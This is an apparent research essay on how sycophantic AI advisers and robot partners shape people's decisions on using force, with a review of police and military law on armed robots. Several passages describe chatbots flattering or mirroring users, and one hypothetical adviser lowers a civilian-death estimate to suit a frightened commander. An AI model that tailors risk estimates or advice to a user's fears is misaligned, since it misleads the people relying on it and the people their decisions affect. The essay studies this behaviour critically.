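Each of the 1,500 participants completed ten of 30 decision tasks, which included sharing money with a stranger, investing savings and judging an economic policy. After reading a task, participants said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without a chat, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Chats lasted two and a half to four minutes.

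The table shows the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely choices varied among people who had no chat.

| | Share of chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | Gap between opposite-leaning people |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

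The ordinary chatbot brought the two groups 0.22 standard deviations closer together, which closed about a fifth of the gap. Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed most of that effect but did not push people further apart than they were without a chat. Results were similar for moral and non-moral tasks. Of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% expected the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap.

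Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users learn from the chatbot's facts and counterarguments while allowing for its bias. If the evidence puts a threat at 40 out of 100 and an adviser adds 10 points whenever a commander wants to strike, a commander who knows this habit hears 50 and subtracts 10. She would overestimate the threat only if the adviser began adding more than 10 points without her noticing. In line with this explanation, people who rarely used AI tools moved less towards the middle than regular users did.

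The experiment is evidence that sycophantic advisers do not always amplify their users' leanings. An adviser can mirror its user (a positive m in the equation R = A + mU) and still move her towards the middle.

Moving toward the middle does not always make a decision about force safer. People who leaned in either direction each moved about 0.1 standard deviations toward the middle, so a commander who wanted to wait could come out of such a conversation slightly readier to strike. Participants also became more confident that they had chosen well, which might make a forceful decision harder to reverse.

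The result could be different in an armed encounter. The participants in these tasks were strangers making unhurried choices for small or imaginary stakes, and nobody was threatening them. The officers in the contagious-fire experiment had 11 seconds, less than a tenth of the length of the shortest chat. The chatbot also seems to have helped by raising points its users had not considered. If an adviser knows only what the officer outside the shop has told it, it has few new facts to offer and might do little more than agree. The result probably applies better to a staff officer who has several hours to plan an operation.

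Conlon and Schwardmann also cite a less reassuring finding, that an AI instructed to be sycophantic left people less willing to repair a past quarrel with someone than an AI instructed to be the opposite. Nobody in that comparison decided without AI, so it cannot show whether sycophantic advice was worse than none.

Advice may also have little effect on behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking to another participant and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

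The lack of a clear effect is surprising because people rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers. It also affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. But each group had only about 140 people, and the results are consistent with the chatbot having reduced donations by as much as £10. The experiment therefore does not rule out that flattery makes people somewhat more selfish.

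Maier and colleagues also found that when they asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. In conversation, the figures it suggested averaged only £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The researchers think the model had adapted to its users' views. Wargames in which language models play national leaders may therefore not show how the same models would advise a person. A model that launches missiles when it plays alone might give milder advice to a cautious commander, and one that is peaceful alone might not stay so with an aggressive commander.

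### Advice about who is an enemy

Advice about a target can be plainly wrong, unlike advice about a donation. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues measured this bias in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were all 25 or younger and had some university education.

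Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most trials, the researchers then showed them a teammate's answer. They described the teammate as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The teammate's answer was right or wrong at random, and people could then keep or change their own.

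In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0% of the time. These rates are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after statistical adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task.

Cadets also paid more attention to their teammate's reliability, changing their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested teammate as for one still in testing (8.5% vs. 4.6%). The public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the teammate was an AI or a human made little difference to either group.

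Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better judgement. That is plausible, but the cadets differed from the public in other ways. They took the survey in 2025, three years after the public, by which time AI was much more familiar. They were also volunteers from a single academy, and they identified planes on a screen while in no danger themselves.

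The researchers also measured algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice from a machine, and reported almost equal rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures are hard to interpret. Only about half of the advice was correct, so if the rates are shares of all trials, people rejected about nine in ten correct identifications. More likely, the count includes many people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Aversion can still be deadly, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their system's correct identification and shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

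Colin Holbrook and colleagues found that people relied much more heavily on machine advice in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In one experiment, 135 students worked with either a life-sized humanoid robot or its image on a screen. The researchers ran another experiment online with 423 people. Participants briefly saw eight aerial pictures, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had.

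After the robot gave its opinion, participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile in the simulation. The researchers had shown them images of children and of the destruction a drone strike causes to make them take the task seriously. The robot warned that it could make mistakes, but it actually agreed or disagreed with participants at random.

When the robot disagreed, students changed their identification in 58% of cases and online participants in 67%. In those cases, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% among students and from 65% to 41% among online participants. Students also reversed their decision about whether to kill in 62% of cases, and online participants in 67%. The robot's body made little difference, as students followed the projected image as readily as the physical robot, and online participants deferred almost as often to a machine that displayed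 its answers in a text box.

In the easier trials, the West Point participants could compare each aircraft with a guide, whereas the symbol in the drone task had already vanished. This may explain much of the difference in how far people deferred. An officer who glimpsed something dark in a man's coat is in a position more like the drone task, since she cannot look at the same moment again. A short video replay from her body camera could bring her closer to the position of the West Point participants.

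Feedback probably matters too. Holbrook and colleagues never told participants whether their answers were right, so they could not find out that the robot was useless. Alarcon (2021), in *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*, a report for the US Air Force, found that people lost more trust in robot partners than in human ones after poor performance. People may therefore quickly stop relying on a poor machine once they see its mistakes. But a pilot who fires at a building on a machine's advice may never learn who was inside.

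### What agreement does to confidence

A partner that mirrors its user would agree with her most of the time, so the most relevant trials are those in which the robot happened to agree. When it agreed, participants kept their answer in about 98% of cases, and their confidence rose by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale. Someone who started near the average of 55 would have ended at about 71, even though the robot's agreement was random and gave them no information.

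The officer outside the shop could gain confidence from her robot's alarm in the same way. However, the experiments had no trials without the robot's opinion, so they cannot show whether agreement made people fire more often than they would have alone.

In both experiments, participants were less likely to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies. If their first answers were split about evenly between the two, a robot that disagreed at random would have led to fewer strikes overall, but more of the remaining strikes would have hit the wrong people. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that bad advice to harm someone may persuade people less than bad advice to hold back.

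Cadets who knew their adviser well were also easier to sway in one direction. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with either a robot or a human assistant in a simulated command centre for three months. The cadets then chose among five ways to distribute deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the soldiers would save all the civilians but kill about six million people, while sacrificing all the civilians would kill about four million.

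The assistant first recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, which meant sacrificing civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human one. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed again. About a third of all cadets ended up more protective of civilians than they were at the start, and only one ended up less protective.

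Tossell and colleagues had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have reconsidered simply because the researchers asked again. The advice to protect civilians always came last, which may have given it an advantage. Still, about half the cadets moved at least briefly towards killing more civilians, and a robot was as persuasive as a person.

The cadets' explanations rarely revealed this influence. At most 8% wrote that they were just following the adviser, while many mentioned the number of deaths or the duty to protect civilians. Officers in the contagious-fire experiment seldom mentioned their colleagues either.

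### Robots that give orders or urge people on

A robot that gives orders relates to people differently from one that offers an opinion. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, adapted Stanley Milgram's experiments from the 1960s. A robot told 20 people to give electric shocks to a learner in the next room, and a professor told another 20 to do the same. The learner was an actor and received no shocks.

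Eighteen people instructed by a robot and eighteen instructed by a professor pressed all ten buttons, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*. The groups were too small to show that robots and professors have equal authority, because the study could easily have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points. But the results do show that many people will obey a robot that tells them to hurt someone, at least in a university laboratory, where they may assume the researchers have made the procedure safe.

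On dull tasks, robots have had less authority than people. SWPS University reported that participants renaming computer files showed 63% obedience under the humanoid robot Pepper and 75% under a human. They also worked more slowly for the robot. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021), a coach urged people to keep searching radar images for hostile vehicles after they had asked to stop. They complied with robots for up to 11 minutes, but complied longer with a human. The researchers found the same pattern in a second group from an organisation with a strict chain of command.

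All these robots acted as supervisors, whereas a police robot would normally be the officer's assistant. *The Robot Made Me Do It*, by Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues, tested the effect of encouragement, which is closer to what an assistant might offer. Participants played a computer game in which they earned more the further they inflated a balloon, but lost those earnings if it burst. Some people played alone, some beside a silent robot and some beside a robot that urged them to take risks.

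The University of Southampton's *The Robot made me do it* (2020) reported that players took greater risks when a robot encouraged them, while a silent robot's presence had no clear effect. A robot may therefore need to say or do something before it makes a person bolder. This is somewhat reassuring about a quiet robot that only carries a camera, but not about one that sounds an alarm or issues warnings.

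Popping a balloon hurts nobody, and the players were not frightened. Evidence on whether people conform to robots is also mixed. *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* cites one experiment in which adults did not adopt the wrong answers of a group of robots, and others in which people did. An officer might well ignore a robot that urged her to be bolder, though the robot outside the shop would be urging her towards something she was already inclined to do. No experiment has tested such encouragement with police.

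### Danger at a distance

A robot can also change an officer's readiness to use force without giving any advice, by facing the danger in her place. Kristian (2020), in *Bad Cop, No Robot*, suggests that an officer who is not in danger may have less reason to escalate, but may also find force easier to use because the robot makes it safer for her.

Kristian worries more about the second possibility and compares robots with SWAT teams, the heavily armed police units that American departments created for hostage-takings and riots. By 2020, fewer than one in ten SWAT raids involved such dangers, and police used most raids to enforce laws on matters such as drugs. An emergency tool can become routine, as SWAT teams did, but that does not prove the same will happen with robots, which have so far seldom applied force.

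Both possibilities can be true at once, because officers use force for different reasons. Suppose an officer uses force when:

pD + B > C + R

Here p is the chance that the man will attack and D is the harm an attack would do, so pD is the defensive reason for force. B is any other benefit of force, such as ending a long standoff. The reasons against force are C, the harm it would do to the man, and R, the risk the officer takes by using it. A robot that goes in front of her lowers both D and R.

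The table applies this rule to two situations, using invented values. The man outside the shop has a 10% chance of attacking. An attack would do 100 units of harm if the officer is near him and 30 if only the robot is, because he might still hurt a bystander. The second man has shut himself in a room and threatens nobody, but ending the standoff early is worth 6 units to the police. In both situations, using force would do 4 units of harm to the man, and an officer without a robot would also face 4 units of risk.

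| Situation | Reasons for force (pD + B) | Costs of force (C + R) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man outside the shop, no robot | 10 | 8 | Use force |
| Man outside the shop, robot in front | 3 | 4 | Hold back |
| Man in a room, no robot | 6 | 8 | Wait |
| Man in a room, robot in front | 6 | 4 | Use force |

The same robot thus prevents force that the officer would have used to defend herself, but causes force whose only purpose is to finish the job. In the Barnstable standoff, the suspect shot a robot dog instead of an officer, which resembles the first case. In the Texas standoff, an operator drove a robot over the suspect, which resembles the second. Neither standoff shows what the police would have done without a robot.

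The robot's position also matters. In the original example, it was beside the officer, so it did not reduce the danger to her, but it let her use force more safely because she could spray the man without going near him. In the model, the reasons for force would stay at 10 while the reasons against it fell to 4, so she would be readier to use force than if she were alone.

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg studied a similar question about drones in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), using games in which national security professionals managed an international crisis. Players were more willing to send an aircraft on a risky mission when it had no crew, but they retaliated less if the other side shot it down. This matches both halves of the model, since having no crew on board made it easier to start an action and left less reason to respond to a loss.

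In RAND's 2020 wargame with autonomous systems, machine speed caused unintended escalation, and players signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. RAND's researchers also concluded that forces with people on board may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones. If the same is true on the street, a man who would not attack an officer might attack a robot. Players in both wargames made decisions about imaginary states, so the results can help in choosing what to test with police but cannot predict what officers will do.

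Distance also affects how people feel about the person they might harm. Doliński, who had also worked on the robot version of Milgram's study, varied who was physically present in a 2024 experiment with 160 people and no robots. People obeyed more when the experimenter was there and less when the learner was. Police who use force through a robot may face the more dangerous combination, with a commander beside the operator and the suspect visible only on a screen.

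Distance also lets an operator pause, ask for a second opinion and rewatch the video without the risk of being shot. A department could use this by requiring a second person to agree before the robot applies force, unless someone is in immediate danger. In the model, such a rule would discourage force in the standoff without exposing any officer to the man.

People may also use force to protect a robot. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* cites an experiment by Fraune and colleagues (2017) in which people who played a competitive game in teams with robots punished human opponents more heavily to spare their own robot teammate. An officer who has patrolled with the same robot for months might likewise use force on a man who kicks it, even though nobody is in danger. A department could discourage this by telling its officers in advance that the robot is replaceable and that damage to it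 is no reason to hurt anyone.

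## What do police rules require of a robot or AI partner?

An American officer who hurt a man only to stop him kicking her robot would find it hard to justify the force in court. She could arrest him for damaging police property and use some force if he resisted, but she has the most legal latitude to use force when a person is in danger. Two Supreme Court decisions from the 1980s set the minimum constitutional restrictions on police use of force.

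*Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) arose after a Memphis officer shot and killed Edward Garner, a 15-year-old burglary suspect, as he climbed a fence. The officer was fairly sure that Garner was unarmed. The Supreme Court ruled that police may not use deadly force to stop a fleeing suspect unless they have probable cause to believe he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to the officer or others. They must also give a warning where feasible.

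*Graham v. Connor* (1989) covers all police force during arrests and stops. Dethorne Graham, who was diabetic, hurried out of a shop because the queue to buy orange juice was too long. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in, and Graham suffered a broken foot during the encounter. The Court ruled that judges must assess force as a reasonable officer on the scene would have seen it, without hindsight. They consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether he was resisting or fleeing. An officer who mistakenly believes someone has a weapon can therefore still act lawfully if the mistake is reasonable.

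In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Court added that judges cannot look only at the moment of threat. If the man outside the shop jerked his hand because a robot rolled towards him, a court could now consider both the robot's advance and the jerk. The Court did not decide whether an officer's role in creating the danger counts against her.

### When the machine did the looking

The *Graham* standard rests on the assumption that the officer perceived the situation directly. A 2009 stop in San Francisco tested that assumption. A plate reader misread one digit of Denise Green's number plate and matched her burgundy Lexus to a stolen grey truck. Police stopped her, pointed guns at her and handcuffed her before anyone compared the plate with the alert. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that a jury could find both the stop and the force unreasonable.

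The officers in Green's case could have checked the machine's result by reading the plate. The officer outside the shop cannot see through a coat, so a court might excuse her for trusting a robot that reported a gun. But the robot might have reported a gun because she was alarmed, and a judge who did not know this could treat the report as independent support for her fear.

American law has a rule about a nonhuman partner that copies its handler, although it concerns searches. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that judges may generally presume that a certified drug dog is reliable. But a defendant can challenge a particular alert, for example by showing that the officer cued the dog, consciously or not. A lawyer could make the same argument about a robot's alarm, and it would be easier to prove if logs showed that the officer's drawn pistol had raised the robot's estimate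 of danger.

A robot can also warn an officer that she is mistaken. Isaacs and colleagues describe a call in Chula Vista, California, about a man waving a gun. The operator of a police drone saw that the "gun" was a lighter and told the responding officers that the man was unarmed. Courts judge an officer on the facts she had, and a warning she heard is one of those facts. If she then shot the man, she would have to explain why a reasonable officer would have disbelieved the warning. If a siren had drowned it out, she could say she didn't know he was unarmed, though the log would show when the robot gave the warning.

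A partner's false alarm may help excuse an officer who fires, while a correct warning is evidence against her if she ignores it. A department worried mainly about lawsuits might therefore prefer a partner that tends to agree with its officers.

### When only the robot is in danger

Shooting at police officers can justify force in return, but Isaacs and colleagues argue that shooting at a police robot hardly does. *Garner* covers threats to the officer or others, and a robot is neither. California's law is more explicit, allowing deadly force only when necessary to defend human life.

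Shots fired at a robot may still be evidence that the shooter is dangerous to people. A bullet that misses a robot can hit a neighbour, and the suspect who shot the robot dog in Barnstable had already fired at police. An officer would have to justify force by the danger to people, and if everyone but the shooter was behind cover, she would usually have time to wait.

Isaacs and colleagues propose a way to decide which police rules should extend to robots. Rules that constrain police, such as limits on how long they may detain someone, should mostly carry over, because a needless detention is as harmful when a robot carries it out. Rules that give police extra powers often should not carry over. For example, an officer may pat down the clothing of someone she has stopped if she reasonably suspects he is armed, because he might attack her. A robot with a distant operator doesn't need this power,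 because the person can't attack the operator.

*Garner*'s warning requirement might become stricter with a robot present. An officer facing a gunman may have no time to warn him, but a robot can warn him at no risk to anyone. A lawyer could argue that the robot made a warning feasible.

### False warnings under British and European law

In England and Wales, criminal and civil courts treat an officer's mistaken belief differently. In a criminal trial, the jury judges her use of force against the facts as she honestly believed them to be, even if her belief was unreasonable. In a civil claim for damages, the belief must also be reasonable, as the House of Lords held in 2008 in a case about an officer who shot an unarmed man during a police raid. An officer who used force because she honestly trusted a robot's false alarm might therefore avoid a conviction but still lose a civil claim if the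 court found that she should have checked it.

European human rights law also covers the people who supplied the bad information. In 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three unarmed members of the Irish Republican Army. The soldiers' superiors had told them that the three had a car bomb and could set it off by remote control, but the car held no bomb. In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights found that the soldiers had good reason to believe what they had been told, so their actions did not violate the right to life. The court still found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated that right, partly because the authorities had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

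The false information in *McCann* came from people, and no court has applied the decision to a robot's alarm. But the court's reasoning would fit a police force that presented a robot's alarms to officers as more certain than they were. In the United States, plaintiffs can also sue a city, but they must show that the city's policy or custom caused the violation.

### Must an officer stop a robot?

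Federal appeals courts have held since the 1970s that an officer can be liable for failing to stop a colleague's excessive force if she knew about it and had a realistic chance to intervene. In 2022, a federal jury convicted two of Derek Chauvin's colleagues of failing to intervene when he killed George Floyd. Colorado made the duty to intervene part of state law in 2020, and an officer who ignores it commits a misdemeanour. California requires departments to have a policy under which an officer who fails to intervene can face the same discipline as the colleague who used the force.

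These rules bind officers because officers can know that force is excessive and can lose their jobs, money or freedom for ignoring it, neither of which is true of a robot. Section 1983, the main federal law for suing police, applies to a "person" who violates someone's rights under state authority. A department can train officers to intervene, as in the New Orleans and ABLE programmes, and can program a robot to object, but the robot itself has no duty to do so.

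Whether an officer must stop a robot depends on who is using the force. If a colleague is steering the robot, the force is the colleague's, and the officer has the same duty to intervene as if the colleague were using a baton. If the robot acted on its own, Colorado's law does not clearly apply, because it refers to force by another peace officer. A court could still hold the officer responsible for the force if she had deployed the robot and could have switched it off.

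*Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), a Supreme Court decision about a roadblock, shows where this might become difficult. Police put a lorry across a road, and a fleeing driver died when he hit it. The Court treated the crash as a seizure under the Constitution because police had put the lorry there to stop him and it did. It contrasted this with an empty police car that slips its brake and pins a passer-by to a wall, which would probably lead to an ordinary injury claim instead.

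A robot that an officer sends to pin a man against a wall is like the roadblock. But if the robot pins him because it unexpectedly copied the officer's shouting, the case may be closer to the runaway car. His constitutional claim might then fail, even though the robot's force served the same purpose as the officer's.

Even a valid constitutional claim may bring an injured person no compensation. Under qualified immunity, officers do not pay damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. Isaacs and colleagues give the example of a man whom a police dog injured while he sat with his arms raised. An earlier case had established that police may not release a dog on someone lying down, but the court found the two situations too different. Each new robot function could give courts another reason to find that no earlier case matches. Isaacs and colleagues expect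 some victims to sue manufacturers instead, and suggest a compensation scheme outside the courts.

A department could close the gap in the duty to intervene with its own policy, which could treat force by a robot like force by a colleague. The policy could also give every officer at the scene a way to stop the robot, because an officer without one might have no realistic chance to intervene.

### Dallas and San Francisco

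In July 2016, a sniper in Dallas killed five police officers and injured nine other people. After negotiations broke down, police killed him by detonating explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot. He was the first person American police killed with a robot. People made every decision, and the robot did not copy anyone's behavior. The sniper was clearly dangerous, so the legal argument was about whether he was still an immediate threat while police had him cornered.

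*San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022) reports that the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 in 2022 to let police use robots armed with explosives in extreme situations where lives were at stake and no alternative was available. The board considered the policy because a new California law required police to list their military-grade equipment and seek approval to use it.

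EFF had urged the supervisors to reject the proposal, arguing that police tend to start using emergency equipment in everyday policing. About a week after the vote, the board reversed it following what Gizmodo called fierce public backlash. Police in neighbouring Oakland had already dropped a similar idea.

According to EFF, San Francisco's reversal made it the first city to ban police from using deadly force through robots, but a sound policy would also cover drones and less-lethal weapons such as pepper spray and Tasers. Lipton and Hussain (2026) point out in *EFF to San Francisco Police* that the city's police have expanded their use of drones faster than they have expanded their written policy.

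### Laws and bills since then

Federal aviation rules prohibit weapons on drones unless the regulator authorises them, but these rules do not apply to ground robots. Isaacs and colleagues found that seven states had addressed weapons on drones by 2023, but that there was almost no regulation of ground robots. Some weapons remain outside the state bans. For example, North Dakota's 2015 law prohibits lethal weapons on police drones but not less-lethal ones.

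Drones are spreading quickly under these rules. In 2023, 225 agencies had federal permission to fly them beyond the operator's sight. By February 2026, more than 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies had clearance to send drones to calls, according to Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026). These drones carry cameras, but their spread makes the question of whether to arm them more urgent.

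Several legislatures have considered going further:

- **California:** A 2024 bill would have banned robots with weapons, with no exception for police. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to Police Magazine (2024).
- **Massachusetts:** A bill that the ACLU of Massachusetts supports would ban mounted weapons and the use of robots to threaten or restrain people. It would also require a warrant before a police robot entered private property, except in emergencies. Bomb squads would be exempt from the weapons ban.
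- **New York State:** One bill would have banned weaponised robots for civilians but not for police, while bills in Montana and Rhode Island would have restricted police too, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*.
- **New York City:** In 2021, council members proposed a ban on armed police robots, which Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended as a model for other places. It did not become law. Councilmember Jennifer Gutiérrez introduced a new bill in April 2026, and Hoodline's *City Council Rushes To Keep NYPD Robo Cops Unarmed* (2026) reports that it would turn an internal police policy into city law. It excludes drones.

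New York's 2026 bill is stricter than the 2021 version in one respect. It covers any use likely to cause physical injury, while the 2021 version covered uses substantially likely to cause death or serious injury.

In June 2026, EFF asked for rules that cover both drones and robots, forbid them to cause any bodily harm and stop governments from buying armed ones. Guariglia (2026) renewed EFF's call for legislation on 30 November in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, warning that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots. That overstates the gap, given the federal rule and the state laws, but it is nearly true of ground robots.

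The robot outside the shop has wheels and a pepper-spray nozzle. The table shows how five of these rules and proposals would apply to it if it were in a place that each one covered.

| Rule or proposal | Spraying the man | Rolling closer and sounding an alarm, with no nozzle fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Federal drone rules | Not covered | Not covered |
| San Francisco's 2022 ban | Not covered | Not covered |
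| Massachusetts bill | Banned | Banned only if it counts as a threat |
| New York City bill of 2026 | Banned | Allowed unless likely to injure him |
| EFF's June 2026 position | Banned | Allowed unless it harms him |

These rules apply regardless of why the robot acts, so they don't distinguish a robot that copies the officer from one that responds to the man. A ban on weapons would stop a robot from copying the officer's most dangerous acts, but not her judgement or tone.

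Software advisers might fall outside the rules. A New York State bill described by the Tenth Amendment Center (2022) defined a robot as an object or system that "senses, processes and acts, to at least some degree". A court would have to decide whether an adviser that only speaks counts as acting.

### The case for narrow uses and the case for a ban

Supporters of armed police robots argue that an operator at a safe distance can judge better and wait longer than a frightened officer. Isaacs and colleagues point out that the delay could give negotiators time to arrive, and that the operator could choose a less harmful weapon. A Taser works only at short range, so an officer often cannot use one safely against an armed person, but a robot can get close.

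Newsom noted in his veto message that police sometimes use remotely operated robots to apply less-lethal force against armed, barricaded people, either to drive them into the open or to protect officers. A total ban would remove that option and might leave police with a more dangerous one, such as sending officers in.

A ban could also fail politically. Isaacs and colleagues imagine a massacre that an armed robot could have stopped if the law had allowed it. Legislators might then rush to drop all restrictions, which would be worse than permitting a few uses under strict rules from the start.

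Isaacs and colleagues do not recommend arming robots, and they rule out autonomous weapons for police entirely. For places that do permit force through robots, they propose stricter standards than those for officers:

- Operators would have strong duties to de-escalate, since they are not in danger.
- Legislators could allow robotic force only where it replaces lethal force with less-lethal force.
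- The weapon would stay locked until a supervisor had approved its use.
- Every use would lead to an independent public review.

Opponents doubt that such limits would hold. Critics told Governing that police may use force more readily when an encounter feels like a video game. When several people share the decision to use a robot's weapon, each may feel less responsible for the result, although Isaacs and colleagues note that a group might also be calmer than one frightened officer. Hackers could take over an armed robot, and qualified immunity could leave the robot's victims without compensation. Asaro adds that the law on force depends on judgements that designers would struggle to build into a machine.

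For these reasons, EFF wants a ban on all weapons on police robots, lethal or not, whether a person or software controls them. A complete ban is also easier to enforce than one with exceptions, because an inspector can check whether a robot has a weapon more easily than judge whether an emergency was extreme enough to justify an exception.

Opponents also argue that keeping robots unarmed depends too much on companies' restraint. Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers have pledged not to arm their products, and Axon paused its plan for Taser drones after its ethics board objected. But in June 2026 EFF reported that Adam Bry, head of the drone maker Skydio, had called it "misguided" for companies to forbid customers to arm drones, in answer to a question about the military. Another company planned trials that autumn in Georgia and Florida schools with drones that could crash into an attacker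 or fire irritants.

Michael White, who found no contagious fire in Philadelphia's shooting records, was less worried about the market. He told Har and Lauer that companies had offered police other aggressive products, including specialised mines for ending standoffs, but departments had not wanted them.

Nobody has compared similar standoffs with and without armed robots, so neither side can show whether such robots would reduce force overall. But the case for narrow uses depends on keeping officers at a distance, so it is much weaker for a robot that patrols beside an officer. The officer is still in danger and afraid, and the robot's weapon gives her no extra time. A legislature could accept Newsom's argument about barricaded suspects and still ban weapons on patrol robots.

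Of the proposed conditions, the supervisor's lock would be the most useful against mirroring, because a frightened officer could not release the weapon by becoming more alarmed. It would work less well if the supervisor relied on the robot's estimate of danger and that estimate had come from the officer.

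## What do military rules require of a machine teammate?

Soldiers in an armed conflict have far more freedom to use force than police. They may lawfully shoot an enemy fighter who is asleep, whereas police may not kill someone who poses no serious threat. Military rules therefore focus on whom soldiers may attack, how much harm to civilians they may risk and who can give permission. International law sets the outer limits, and rules of engagement narrow them for a particular operation. National policies add requirements for weapons that choose targets or help people choose them.

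### Law and rules of engagement

The law of armed conflict makes three main demands of an attacker:

- **Distinction:** attack fighters and military objects, but not civilian objects or civilians who are taking no part in the fighting.
- **Proportionality:** do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- **Precautions:** do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose methods that limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

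The fullest statement of these rules is in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic principles as binding.

van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, give an example from a US colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether there are families inside. The soldiers can destroy the building with artillery or an air strike, move in and shoot at the fighters directly, or withdraw. Van Diggelen and colleagues think that distinction and proportionality offer little guidance in such a case.

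A machine partner that mirrored the commander could make the choice look easier than it is. Suppose an air strike would kill everyone in a building, and an AI adviser estimates a 60% chance that a family of five is inside. The expected toll is three civilian deaths. If the adviser lowered its estimate to 20% because the commander was frightened and wanted to strike, the expected toll would fall to one. The law doesn't set a number at which civilian deaths become excessive, but the commander would be weighing the military advantage against a figure that was lowered because he was afraid.

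The duty to take precautions is a better safeguard here because it requires the commander to verify who is inside, and an estimate that only reflects his own fear does not do that. But he can discount the estimate only if he knows how the machine adviser reached it.

Rules of engagement are orders about when and how forces may fight. They can be stricter than the law, but they cannot permit what it forbids. Commanders can restrict force further through other orders, including air-defence settings such as "weapons tight". In 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, limited air strikes on homes to a few prescribed conditions, with an exception for self-defence when troops had no other option. A frightened commander would have to judge whether that exception applied, and a machine adviser that copied his judgement would tend to confirm that it did.

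American rules also let soldiers fire in self-defence at someone who shows hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force. Soldiers often have to infer this from a person's movements. If a robot reported hostile intent because the soldier beside it had raised his rifle, he could take the report as permission to fire when it only reflected his own fear.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also covers non-lethal force, so it would apply to an army version of the robot outside the shop, which has a pepper-spray nozzle. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not apply if the nozzle were removed.

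Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find possible targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot.

Both kinds must pass realistic tests, including tests against enemies who adapt. They must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If they can't, they must stop or ask the operator for further input. Operators must be able to see what the system is doing and have clear procedures for turning its functions off.

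Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Congress addressed notification of these waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (AGORA).

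The 2023 text may no longer be current. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the department to update the directive by 3 September and then review it every year. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update.

The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", which could discourage designers from building a machine that objects to orders. But it defines the chain of command as people exercising authority to achieve a lawful objective, so a machine that flagged an unlawful order would not obviously violate this requirement. The memorandum is also meant to prevent companies from disabling military AI systems, or from materially changing them without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer would therefore probably need the government's agreement to make its machine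 refuse certain requests.

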